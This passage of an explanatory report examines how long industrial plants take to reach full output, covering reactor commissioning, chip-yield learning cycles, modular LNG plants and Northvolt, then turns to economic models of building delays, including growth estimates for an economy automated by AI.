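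| Commercial operation | 31 Jul 2023 | 29 Apr 2024 | 1 May 2023 | About Apr 2026 |
| Total | 9.5 months | 8.4 months | 25 months | About 23 months |

Flamanville 3 took almost a year to get from grid connection to full power, which it reached on 14 December 2025. Two stops for technical work took up about half of that time, while the regulator's reviews seem to have added little. EDF had permission to go above 25% power on 31 January, but it took the reactor offline in February and reconnected it on 19 April. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville 3 full power delayed until autumn* reports work on a cooling system and the turbine-generator during that stop. The second stop, from June to October, was for work on safety valves. The reactor reached full power two days after EDF got permission in December to go above 80%.

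EDF's output figures for the whole Flamanville site and its two older reactors imply that the new reactor produced about 2.2 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 15% of what it could have produced at full power all year. Its tests ended in spring 2026, and it was due to stop again on 26 September for about 350 days. During the stop, EDF is to carry out thousands of inspections and repairs and replace the reactor's steel lid, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

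The lid's steel had an uneven composition, and the regulator had allowed EDF to use it only for a limited time. *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026) argues that EDF should have waited for the new lid, and that this would have delayed the start by only a few months. EDF instead used the old lid, turning about 100 tonnes of steel into radioactive waste. But by the paper's own account, the new lid arrived in June 2026, two years after fuel loading. Had EDF waited, it would have lost those two years and still had most of the start-up tests to do.

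Olkiluoto 3 was originally due in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO completes Final Takeover of Olkiluoto 3*. The reactor took nine months after fuel loading to reach a chain reaction, partly because an overhaul of the turbine ran late. In May 2022 workers found loose metal in the turbine's steam system, and repairs lasted until August. The reactor reached full power in September, but in October inspectors found cracks in all four pumps that feed water to its steam generators. Regular production began in April 2023.

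Vogtle 4 took 256 days to go from fuel loading to commercial operation, compared with 290 for Vogtle 3. It took longer to get from fuel loading to the first chain reaction, at 181 days compared with 143, because a coolant pump motor failed and had to be replaced. It then reached commercial operation in 75 days, compared with 147 for Vogtle 3. Vibrating pipes delayed both units, but the engineers could fix the problem more quickly at Vogtle 4 because they had already dealt with it at Vogtle 3.

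The largest time saving at Vogtle 4, compared with Vogtle 3, came before fuel loading. Hot tests lasted about three months at Vogtle 3 and six weeks at Vogtle 4. After the tests, nearly 15 months passed before fuel loading at Vogtle 3, while workers corrected electrical cables and completed missing inspection records. At Vogtle 4, the gap was three and a half months. The whole period from the start of hot tests to commercial operation took 27 months at Vogtle 3 and 13 months at Vogtle 4.

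### The same designs in China

In 2018 Sanmen 2, an AP1000 like the Vogtle reactors, went from fuel loading to commercial operation in four months. Taishan 2, an EPR, also took four months in 2019. The first reactor at each site had taken longer, five months for Sanmen 1 and eight for Taishan 1. China had also been building reactors continuously for years, so its crews had recent practice, while Vogtle's crews were starting the first new US design in decades.

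Counting from fuel loading makes China look somewhat faster than it was, because Sanmen 1 finished its hot tests in mid-2017 but received permission to load fuel only in April 2018. Sanmen 2 later stood idle for much of 2019 because of a defective coolant pump, and Taishan 1 shut down for about a year from July 2021 after some fuel rods were damaged. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* reports that EDF therefore plans to use reinforced fuel at Flamanville. A longer start-up might have caught the pump defect, but the fuel damage took years to appear. Four months is therefore a realistic time for starting a reactor whose parts work, but it is not long enough to find every fault.

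### What predicts a slow start

Reactors are too few for good statistics, but there are many more chemical plants, refineries and ore-processing works, which also have to start up. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) of RAND collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants in North America for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Most were pioneer plants, meaning they used some technology commercially for the first time.

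Companies had planned on an average of three and a half months for start-up, but it took seven. In the first three months the plants produced about 40% of the output they were designed for. The main measure of performance was average output in months 7 to 12, which was chosen to exclude ordinary early problems. Output in that period averaged 72% of design capacity, and 22 of the 43 plants with data missed the usual minimum goal of 85%. A plant that still ran badly after a year seldom improved much without major rebuilding.

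Four facts about a plant explained about 90% of the variation in this measure:

output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7 × N + 0.33 × B − 4.1 × W − 17.9 × S

N is the number of process steps that no commercial plant had used before. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations known from earlier plants. These equations track how much heat and material enters and leaves each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. W is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble engineers had developing the plant's waste handling. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids, and 0 if it handles liquids or gases.

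A plant that turns crushed rock into fuel, with three new steps, a quarter of its balances known and a waste rating of 3, has an expected output of 85.8 − 29.1 + 8.3 − 12.3 − 17.9, or about 35% of design. A liquids plant with one new step, 70% of its balances known and a waste rating of 2 would reach about 91%. Proving two of the rock plant's new steps in another commercial plant would raise its expected output to 54%, but the company would have to build and run that other plant first.

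The number of new steps mattered more than their cost or their share of the plant. This makes sense when the steps form a chain, because a failure in any major step can stop the rest. If three new steps each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the chain works 73% of the time. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design output, and the others averaged 66%. Plant size and the total number of steps made no difference once the other factors were taken into account.

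Plants that processed solids averaged 49% of design output, while the others averaged 84%. According to the equation, about half of that gap came from handling solids, and most of the rest came from knowing fewer of the balances in advance. Powders and lumps clog and wear down equipment, and they are much harder to model than liquids. Newer plants have had the same problem. POET-DSM opened a factory in Iowa in 2014 to make ethanol from maize stalks and cobs, but spent about three years getting the first treatment step to work reliably. In 2019 it announced that it would stop commercial production there.

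The equation would probably be less accurate for new plants than for the 43 used to build it, because the researchers chose its four factors from a long list after seeing the results. They warned companies to check it against their own records. Still, a company can estimate all four factors from an early diagram of the process, long before it starts building, and Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explains how.

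Merrow and colleagues also showed how expensive a slow start can be. In their example, a shale-oil plant running at 85% of capacity throughout its life could sell oil for less than $40 a barrel and still earn a 15% return. If it ran at 30% for the first three years and then at 90% for the next 17, it would need more than $50 a barrel for the same return.

### Starting one module at a time

A plant made of many identical modules can start some of them while workers are still building the rest. The RAND researchers noted that for such plants it might be better to measure each module's start-up separately.

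Two plants that liquefy natural gas for shipping show the difference between using a few large production lines and many small ones. LNG Canada, in British Columbia, has two large lines and shipped its first cargo in mid-2025, but Reuters reported in July that technical problems were holding the first line below half its capacity. Plaquemines, in Louisiana, has 36 much smaller lines that arrived from factories largely assembled. It produced its first liquefied gas in December 2024 and had most of the lines running within a year. Losing one line reduces capacity by about 3% at Plaquemines and by half at LNG Canada.

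Modules help less when they share a faulty part. Calcasieu Pass, which Venture Global built before Plaquemines, shipped its first cargo in March 2022 but did not declare commercial operation until April 2025. The company blamed problems with the power station that serves all 18 lines. In the meantime it sold hundreds of cargoes at market prices, which were higher than its long-term contract prices. Customers accused it of prolonging commissioning for profit. Arbitrators rejected Shell's claim but upheld BP's. The official end of commissioning can therefore depend on contracts as well as on the state of the machinery.

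Data centres are even easier to start in parts, because the computers arrive tested and each rack can work before the next one is installed. The AI company xAI said it began training a model in Memphis in 2024 only 19 days after the first rack arrived.

Small reactors could bring some of this advantage to nuclear power, but operators still have to show that a new design works. China's HTR-PM plant has two small reactors that drive one turbine and use fuel in the form of graphite balls. Operators began loading the fuel in August 2021, and commercial operation started about 28 months later, in December 2023. This took seven times as long as at Sanmen 2, also in China, which suggests that the novelty of a design can matter more than the size of the reactor.

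### Proposals to shorten start-up

The evidence is strongest for standard designs. South Korea's nuclear industry built four identical reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. They took about 7.5, 6, 4.5 and 5.5 months to go from grid connection to commercial operation. Experience helped, although the last unit was slower than the third. A standard design can also reduce the number of tests. US regulators let Vogtle's owners skip certain tests that the first AP1000s in China had already passed. This is reasonable for tests of the design, but each new reactor still needs tests for faulty parts and bad workmanship.

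Factory testing can find some of those faults earlier, when they are cheaper to repair. It works best for parts that a factory can run under realistic conditions, such as pumps and control cabinets. It is harder to find pipes that vibrate only when connected to the rest of the plant. Factory work can also go wrong. Vogtle's builders ordered large prefabricated sections from a factory in Louisiana, but many arrived late or needed correction on site.

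A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant, which engineers update to match the real one. They can connect the plant's control software to it and rehearse start-up procedures before the machinery is ready. Researchers in Munich reported in 2007 that, in an experiment, testing control software on a virtual machine beforehand cut the time needed to commission the real one by 75%. That was a small production system, and software errors caused much of its delay. The long stops at Olkiluoto and Flamanville were mainly for pumps, valves and turbines, so a similar saving there seems unlikely.

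AI could shorten the search for a fault's cause. Research systems often identify more than 95% of faults correctly, but usually in simulated reactors, where the researchers choose which faults can occur. Nobody seems to have measured how much time such a system saves in starting a real reactor. At Olkiluoto, an instant diagnosis of the cracked pumps would have shortened the investigation, but the owner would still have had to obtain and test new parts. AI might save more time on paperwork. If software had flagged each missing inspection record at Vogtle 3 right away, workers could have completed the records during construction instead of while the finished reactor waited for fuel.

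## Chip factories: raising yield one production cycle at a time

A new chip process can go straight into production, without the kind of safety tests a new reactor has to pass before it can run at full power. At first, many of the chips don't work. The share that work, called the yield, rises as engineers find the faults and change the process. They often have to wait months to see whether a change helped, because a silicon wafer (the disc that carries the chips) typically spends 12 to 20 weeks in the factory.

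### Why so many early chips fail

A modern wafer is 300 mm across and has room for about 640 chips of one square centimetre each. Machines build the chips in layers by depositing thin films, printing patterns on them with light and etching away the unwanted parts. Each batch of wafers, called a lot, goes through hundreds to thousands of steps, according to *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026). A speck of dust or a film slightly too thin can ruin a chip at any step.

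If defects land at random, the average number per chip is the chip's area, A, times the number of defects per square centimetre, D. The chance that a chip has none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 61%. Cutting defects to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the yield to 90%, so the wafer carries about 580 working chips instead of 390. Processing the wafer costs about the same in both cases, so each working chip costs a third less.

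Defects from different steps add up, so every step has to be extremely reliable. If a process has 1,000 equally reliable steps, a yield of 90% means that each step ruins only one chip in 10,000. If each ruins one in 2,000, the yield is 61%.

Defects lower the yield of large chips most. A chip of eight square centimetres, about the size of the largest AI processors, would have a yield of 45% at the lower defect density and 2% at the higher one. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, points out that the formula underestimates the yield of large chips, because defects cluster on some chips and leave others free of them. A common alternative formula that allows for clustering gives 47% and 6%.

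Many losses follow a recognisable pattern, such as failures around the wafer's edge. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and a colleague surveyed factories at five companies and found that patterned losses were larger than random ones for eight of the 11 products they analysed. Engineers can usually reduce patterned losses faster than random ones, because the pattern is a clue to the cause.

### Three or four results a year

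Chips spend about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and advanced chips spend 14 to 20 weeks, according to 2021 figures from the US Semiconductor Industry Association reported in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). In *Up and Running with Rapidus*, Koike (2025) gives 120 days, or about 17 weeks, as standard. He heads Rapidus, a Japanese company that hopes to win customers by being faster, so he has a reason to choose a high figure, but his is within the association's range for advanced chips. Packaging and final tests can add four to eight weeks, according to the industry association ECIA, but engineers can measure yield before then by testing the chips while they are still on the wafer.

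Wafers spend most of this time in queues. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time*, a post on an industry forum, jms_embedded estimates that the total is three to five times the processing time, so a 120-day process would include only 24 to 40 days of processing. Chipmaking machines are so expensive that owners keep them busy, and wafers have to wait for a machine to become free. This gives the factory high throughput but makes each wafer take longer. Owners could shorten the queues by buying more machines or starting fewer wafers.

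If each learning cycle depends on the result of the last, the number of cycles in a year is 365 divided by the days per cycle. The table assumes engineers take two weeks to test the wafers, find the cause of a fault and choose a change. The last column assumes they do all this instantly.

| Type of lot | Days in the factory | Cycles a year | Cycles with instant diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
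| Advanced chip, slow end of the 2021 range | 140 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Advanced chip, Koike's figure | 120 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average chip | 84 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Priority lot, Koike's figure | 50 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Priority lot, Rapidus's target | 15 | 12.6 | 24.3 |

Faster thinking barely helps while a lot takes 120 days, but it would almost double the number of cycles if a lot took 15.

A large factory can have thousands of lots in process, and separate teams can fix unrelated faults in parallel. But Leachman found that many losses become visible only after engineers have dealt with larger ones. Faults in the transistors, which are made early in the process, tend to hide faults in the wiring above them. The number of production cycles in a year limits how fast engineers can work through a series of faults hidden in this way.

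In Leachman's survey, factories making the chips introduced around 1999 cut the share of chips they lost by an average of 6.5% a month, a rate that halves losses in ten months. Losses on the best product halved in about five months, while those on the worst would have taken 33, so much depended on how the companies worked. Today it takes about a year to reach a commercially useful yield with an advanced process, compared with three to six months for older ones, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*.

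### Getting results sooner

Engineers can learn a lot before a wafer is finished. The narrow strips between chips, where a saw will later cut, have room for simple test circuits. Factories typically measure some of these just after adding the first layer of metal, to check whether the transistors work. If that layer comes halfway through a 120-day process, engineers get the result two months before the wafer is finished. They can also send wafers through only the few steps they want to study. This may take only days, but it doesn't show how those steps interact with the rest.

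Inspection machines scan sample wafers between steps. Engineers compare these scans with the final test results to learn which defects make chips fail. Factories spend more than $20 billion a year on inspection, measurement and the software that controls the process, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. Inspection tends to draw attention to particles, which are easy to photograph. One company in Leachman's survey admitted, "We work on the problems that we can see."

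A priority lot goes to the front of every queue. By Koike's figures, this cuts 120 days to 50, but it makes the other lots wait longer, so a factory can prioritize only a few. Rapidus also wants to process every wafer individually, whereas most factories process wafers in large batches for some steps. Engineers could then adjust the process for one wafer, inspect it and apply the change to the next. The company's first test lot took just under 13 days in June 2025, but the factory was new and had hardly any queues, and Rapidus reported only that the transistors worked. It plans mass production for 2027, so its 15-day and 50-day figures are still targets.

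Engineers can also test several recipes in one lot. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes the usual method. Half of a lot's 25 or so wafers get the new recipe at one step, and all of them go through the other steps together. But yields vary a lot even between wafers treated identically. Bohn simulated such experiments with yield data from five factories. With 12 wafers per recipe, engineers would have missed a 3% improvement between 18% and 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With three wafers per recipe, they could miss even a 10% improvement up to a third of the time.

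Most yield improvements after the first year were between 0.5% and 3%, small enough for normal variation between lots to hide easily. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, the factory with the least variation would have needed 41 lots, or two weeks of production at 20 lots a week. The factory with the most would have needed 630 lots, or seven months. A factory with less variation can therefore learn whether a change worked sooner, even if its wafers take just as long to make.

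### Producing or experimenting

Wafers used for experiments take up machine time that could go to chips for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) modelled this conflict in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. During ramp-up, prices are high, so every lost wafer is expensive, but knowledge gained early is worth more because it improves all later production.

Suppose a factory can process 10,000 wafers a month with a yield of 40%. It uses a tenth of them for experiments, which raise the yield by one percentage point a month but produce nothing to sell. If each improvement took effect immediately, the factory would make up for the lost output in eight months. If each came four months late because of the time wafers spend in the factory, this would take about 15 months, and the price of the chips might have fallen a lot by then. Long production cycles therefore slow learning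 and make experiments less profitable.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them. Economists had previously treated learning mainly as a by-product of production volume. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a separate development factory, located it close to the main one and used the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process also slowed improvement in older ones because engineers were moved to the new one.

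Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, found that factories that started with many defects struggled to catch up with those that started with few. They estimated that poor yield could add almost $14 to the cost of a memory chip that would otherwise cost about $15. But being late to market cost even more, because prices fell quickly. This helps explain why companies begin production with a process they don't yet understand well.

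From about 1991, Intel copied its development factory exactly when opening new ones, down to the model of each machine, and allowed almost no changes until yields were high. A change that improves one step can upset others and make earlier lessons useless. The drawback of copying is that new factories open with old equipment. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, showed mathematically that it can be better to postpone even a free improvement if the company knows little about the process, the product will sell for only a short time and learning is difficult. Their model supports the logic of the strategy, but their evidence that it worked is mainly a comparison of two Intel ramp-ups, and the Intel Foundation helped fund the research.

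### TSMC and Intel in 2025 and 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production with its 2-nanometre process in the fourth quarter of 2025. It planned to ramp up five factories in 2026, and it says yield is improving faster than it did for the previous 3-nanometre process, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). The company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has only described the yield as "good", so outsiders can't check how high it is. Using five factories increases output and gives engineers more wafers to learn from, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to make each wafer.

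TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because they need close contact with its researchers, Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. This agrees with Hatch and Mowery's findings about distance in the 1990s. TSMC also begins raising yield years before production. Test memory chips made with A14, its next major process, already have a yield of almost 90%, about two and a half years ahead of mass production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* cautions that a memory chip repeats one simple pattern, so customers can't use this figure to predict the yield of a processor.

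Intel has given more detail about 18A, its rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. In November 2025 Intel executive John Pitzer said yields had improved by about 7% a month over the previous seven or eight months (Campbell, 2025, *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*). In May 2026 chief executive Lip-Bu Tan put the rate at 7% to 8% (TrendForce, 2026, *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected*). Neither explained what the percentage refers to. A gain of seven percentage points every month from April 2025 to May 2026 would have raised yield by 91 points, which is hardly possible. A monthly increase of 7% of the existing yield is more plausible, and would have multiplied it by about 2.4 over the 13 months.

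A wafer takes several months to make, but Intel can report progress every month because wafers leave the factory every day. The gains in May come partly from changes engineers made to early steps in winter and partly from changes to late steps a few weeks before. In July, Intel said 18A yields were still ahead of plan and its factories had shortened their cycle times, but it did not say by how much (Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026)).

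### What AI has improved so far

Few measurements of AI's effect in working chip factories have been published. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2026 industry analysis that linked AI to 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. Even a gain that small can shorten queues considerably. In the simplest queueing model, the total time a lot spends at a machine, including waiting, is the processing time divided by the share of the day the machine is idle. If machines are busy 75% of the time, a lot takes four times its processing time, which is roughly typical for a chip factory. If every machine became 5% faster and the owner started no extra wafers, a 120-day process would take about 100 days. During a ramp-up, though, the owner would probably start more wafers, and the queues would lengthen again.

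AI could also reduce the number of experiments. In 2023 researchers at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop an etching step in a simulator at the lowest cost. Engineers did better at first, when data were scarce, but algorithms were better at fine-tuning. An expert who handed over to an algorithm partway reached the target for about half the cost of the best engineer working alone. A real process has hundreds of such steps that affect one another, so the saving over a whole ramp-up could be quite different.

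### Northvolt

The Swedish company Northvolt ran out of money before it could ramp up its battery factory at Skellefteå. The plant was designed to make 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year but struggled to get beyond one, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?*. BMW cancelled a $2 billion order in June 2024. When Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection in the United States that November, it had about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion in debt. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025, and production stopped in June.

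A battery takes only a few weeks to make, including slow first charges and a period in storage to reveal faults. Northvolt could see the result of a change much sooner than a chip factory can, so long production cycles are unlikely to explain its slow progress. The company blamed "significant internal challenges" in the ramp-up. It had also been trying to produce its own electrode materials, but dropped that plan in 2024 to concentrate on batteries. Too many new processes at once may have stretched its engineers, as with the chipmakers that Hatch and Mowery studied, but this is a guess.

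The court-appointed administrators have mostly dealt with the company's assets and debts. One of them, Jonas Premfors, examined a Northvolt subsidiary responsible for expanding the factory and found no fraudulent accounting or unlawful transfers, although suppliers were still owed about $720 million (Bloomberg's *Trustee of Bankrupt Northvolt Unit Says Board Liability Unlikely* (2025)). That makes fraud a less likely explanation, but no administrator seems to have published what went wrong on the production lines.

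The factory improved near the end. Northvolt said in March 2025 that output from its production lines had doubled since September and that yield had improved by 50%. The chief executive of Lyten, the US company that agreed in August to buy most of Northvolt's assets, said yields had reached the 90% range before production stopped, according to Reuters' *Northvolt ramped up production of quality batteries before halting operations*. The two statements would fit a rise from about 60% to 90%. By its last months, however, the factory was running only one line, for the truck maker Scania, and good yield on one line is weak evidence that Northvolt could have run a 16-gigawatt-hour plant at full capacity.

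## Building delays in models of business cycles and growth

Northvolt had to pay for its factory years before it could sell many batteries from it. Time-to-build, or the gestation lag, is the delay between spending on new capital (factories, machines and infrastructure) and getting any output from it. Economists first studied it as a possible cause of booms and recessions. More recently it has come up in forecasts of how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow. A one-year delay, which hardly matters when output grows by 2% a year, matters a great deal when output doubles every few months.

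### Kalecki's investment cycle

In *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*, Kalecki (1935) showed that a delay of a few months in delivering equipment could produce a cycle lasting ten years. In his model, companies order more equipment when business is good and less when they already have plenty. Making the equipment creates business for other companies, so a rise in orders encourages further orders. When the equipment arrives, companies have more capacity and less reason to buy. They cut their orders, but equipment ordered earlier keeps arriving, so they end up with too much. Orders stay low until enough equipment has worn out.

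Let J be the amount by which orders exceed what companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and θ the delay in years. Kalecki's equation is:

J′(t) = (m / θ) × (J(t) − J(t − θ)) − n × J(t − θ)

J′ is the rate at which J changes, m measures how strongly orders respond to business activity, and n measures how strongly a larger stock of equipment discourages new orders. From German data, Kalecki estimated the delay θ at 0.6 years, an average of about six months for machinery and eight for buildings. With m at 0.95 and n at 0.121, orders rise and fall in a ten-year cycle. If θ is zero, the cycle disappears, and a surge in orders fades by half every three and a half months.

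Kalecki chose m and n partly so that the waves would neither grow nor die out, so his model shows that a building delay can cause cycles, but not that it causes the real ones. The delay remained central to his thinking. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, Kalecki (1968) used it to argue that investment determines profits rather than the reverse, because companies decide on each year's investment in advance but cannot decide how much they will sell.

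### Kydland and Prescott's model

Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used building delays to help explain how much investment, hours worked and other quantities vary, how closely each follows output, and why output that is above its trend in one quarter tends to stay above it in the next. In their model, random changes in productivity start booms and recessions, and the delays help spread the effects over time.

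Every project in the model takes four quarters, and a quarter of its cost falls in each. If n(t) is the total cost of the projects that companies start in quarter t, their investment in that quarter is:

investment = (n(t) + n(t − 1) + n(t − 2) + n(t − 3)) / 4

Only the first term depends on a new decision. Companies keep paying for projects they started in a boom after the boom has passed, and they cannot expand at once when they want to. Kydland and Prescott compared the model with postwar US data and called the fit "surprisingly good" for something so simple.

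Later tests were less favourable to the building delay. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (Altug, 1985) estimated a very similar model statistically and got conflicting results. The model left much of the variation in investment unexplained for both buildings and equipment. In 1991 Geert Rouwenhorst found that the delay added little persistence to output. Most of the persistence came from the productivity changes, which Kydland and Prescott had assumed to be long-lasting. Many later models left the delay out.

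A rough calculation shows why it made so little difference. Suppose companies' yearly investment equals about a tenth of their capital. If investment jumps by 10% and the extra capital arrives nine months late, the capital stock is 0.75% smaller than it would have been without the delay. Capital contributes about a third of output, so output is about 0.25% lower. A recession usually reduces output by several times as much.

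In *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Christiano and Todd (1996) assumed that a company spends little in the first quarter because it is still planning. This change in the timing of spending brought the model closer to the data on how long booms last, when investment rises, and the tendency of productivity to rise before hours worked.

In some industries the delay may steady investment. In a 2014 study of the market for bulk cargo ships, Myrto Kalouptsidi estimated that investment would be higher and more volatile without building delays. If ships were available immediately, owners would buy them to profit from even a short boom, but with a wait of two years or more, the boom may be over before the ship arrives.

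### How long building takes

Kydland and Prescott's building time of four quarters is somewhat short for a factory. The economist Thomas Mayer found in 1960 that industrial projects took an average of 22 months, of which the first seven went to planning. Christiano and Todd also cite a study by Robert Krainer of 25 projects, most of which took one to two years. In all of them, companies spent less than 5% of the total cost in the first three months. Krainer counted from the date a company's board approved the project, so he missed any earlier planning.

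Petya Koeva's *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (2000) found that new plants took about two years to build in most industries, and roughly as long in booms as in recessions. Times ranged from about a year for rubber factories to about seven years for utilities. Equipment usually arrives within months, but Matthias Meier's more recent work on US order books shows that the wait varies a lot and lengthens when supply chains break down. For commercial buildings, David Glancy and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that planning alone takes about a year and a half, and that developers abandon roughly 40% of projects at that stage.

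Physical processes seem to account for only a small part of these building times. Concrete takes days or weeks to harden, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. AI could probably shorten the planning, which made up about a third of Mayer's 22 months.

Planning time also has a different effect from construction time. It matters for business cycles because it delays a company's response to a surprise. In an economy that grows steadily, engineers can design the next factory while builders are still working on the current one. Starting the planning early uses few materials, while construction ties up steel and machines that could otherwise be used for production.

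### What a delay does to long-run growth

In most models of economic growth, each additional machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. Long-run growth then depends on population and technology, and a building delay lowers output without changing its eventual growth rate. If robots could do all the work, an economy could increase its workforce along with its machines. Economists often represent such an economy with the AK model, in which output is productivity, A, times the capital stock, K.

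Suppose that a share s of output goes into new capital, that this capital starts producing after T years, and that a fraction d of existing capital wears out each year. Then:

K′(t) = sA × K(t − T) − d × K(t)

If capital grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) when work began on the capital that is arriving today. Substituting this into the equation gives:

g + d = sA × e^(−gT)

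At a growth rate of 3% a year, a two-year delay reduces the flow of new capital by only 6%. At a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously, output multiplies by 2.7 every year and the same delay reduces the flow by 86%.

The table shows what happens with a one-year delay if nothing wears out.

| sA (per year) | Doubling time with no delay | Growth rate with a one-year delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
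| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 months | 0.57 | 15 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 1.75 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 3.39 | 2.5 months |

A hundredfold rise in sA makes growth only six times as fast, and each further gain in productivity adds less to growth than the last. The economy can still double in less time than it takes to build a factory, because builders complete new factories all the time.

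Running more projects at once does not remove this limit, because unfinished capital cannot help to build more. An economy might start with one factory that produces enough materials in a year to build 100 more, each of which takes a year to complete. The owners can start all 100 during the first year, but they still have only one working factory at the end of it. They have 101 at the end of the second year and 5,201 at the end of the third. The equation already assumes that they start every project they have materials for, and only working factories can supply more materials.

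Shortening the delay raises growth more than improving productivity does only if the economy is already growing fast. When sA is 1, doubling it raises the growth rate by 50%, while halving the delay raises it by 24%. When sA is 100, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 16%, while halving the delay raises it by 69%.

These figures assume that builders commit all the materials on the first day. If they use them evenly over the construction period, and nothing wears out, the growth rate becomes:

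g = ln(1 + sAT) / T

With a one-year construction period, this gives 0.69 when sA is 1 and 4.6 when sA is 100. Growth is somewhat faster than before, but it still rises only with the logarithm of productivity.

Patrick Asea and Paul Zak (1999) developed a more complete model by adding a building delay to a standard growth model with diminishing returns, in which people choose how much to save. They showed that the economy approaches its long-run level in waves, and that for some parameter values the waves never die out. Mauro Bambi (2008) did the same for the AK model and found that the delay causes both Kalecki's cycles and the slower growth in the equation above. The economy oscillates on its way to steady growth, and a longer delay lowers the long-run growth rate.

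### Binder's estimates for an automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for a whole economy in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI and robots do all the work, but that production otherwise uses the methods of 2017. US government tables for that year record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others. Binder combines these tables with data on the buildings and machines each industry owned, and calculates the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced.

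With no delays, and with factories running around the clock except for maintenance, the growth rate is 0.79 and output doubles in 10 to 11 months. Binder then adds separate delays for buildings and equipment, which each make up about half of the capital. He sets the average delay for a building at half its construction time, because builders install the last materials just before they finish. The table uses his results for an average equipment delay of about five weeks.

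| Construction time for buildings | Average delay | Growth rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

Halving the construction time is a good approximation at these growth rates, though it would overstate growth if output doubled much faster. Even four-year construction adds only six months to the doubling time. The delay has a modest effect because a factory using 2017 methods takes a long time to produce its own value in new capital, so the wait for it to open is only part of what slows growth.

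After also allowing for costlier mining and energy, Binder arrives at a doubling time of 1.2 years, or nine months if machines never stop. For both figures, Binder still assumes that people consume nothing. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months if half of it were available for reinvestment.

Delays matter more at the start. Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth, so it would have to expand those industries before it could build many power stations. Binder's second post estimates that energy output would first double in 2.4 years without delays and in about four years with realistic ones. The next doubling would take roughly half as long. If the economy invested only 30% of its output and new capital took a year to become productive, the first doubling would take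 almost seven years. Binder notes that early delays could be longer because builders would be learning to use robots, although some of the shift towards automation might happen before AI can do everything.

Binder also estimates that output could double every four to eight months if producers changed their methods. They could leave out offices and other things only human workers need, bring average plants closer to the best ones, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap. Binder gives each industry its own delay in this calculation, and finds that delays reduce growth more than before because the economy is growing faster.

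### Objections and replies

Some economists expect AI to add little to growth because human services will become expensive, or because new ideas are getting harder to find. Binder replies that neither prevents factories from building more factories, and that his calculation requires no new ideas. This is a fair reply about physical output, which is all he tries to predict, but it doesn't show how much better off people would be.

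Another objection is that robots may be unable to do some tasks. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that more people can finish sooner, but if the remaining task is waiting for a test result, adding workers would not shorten the wait.

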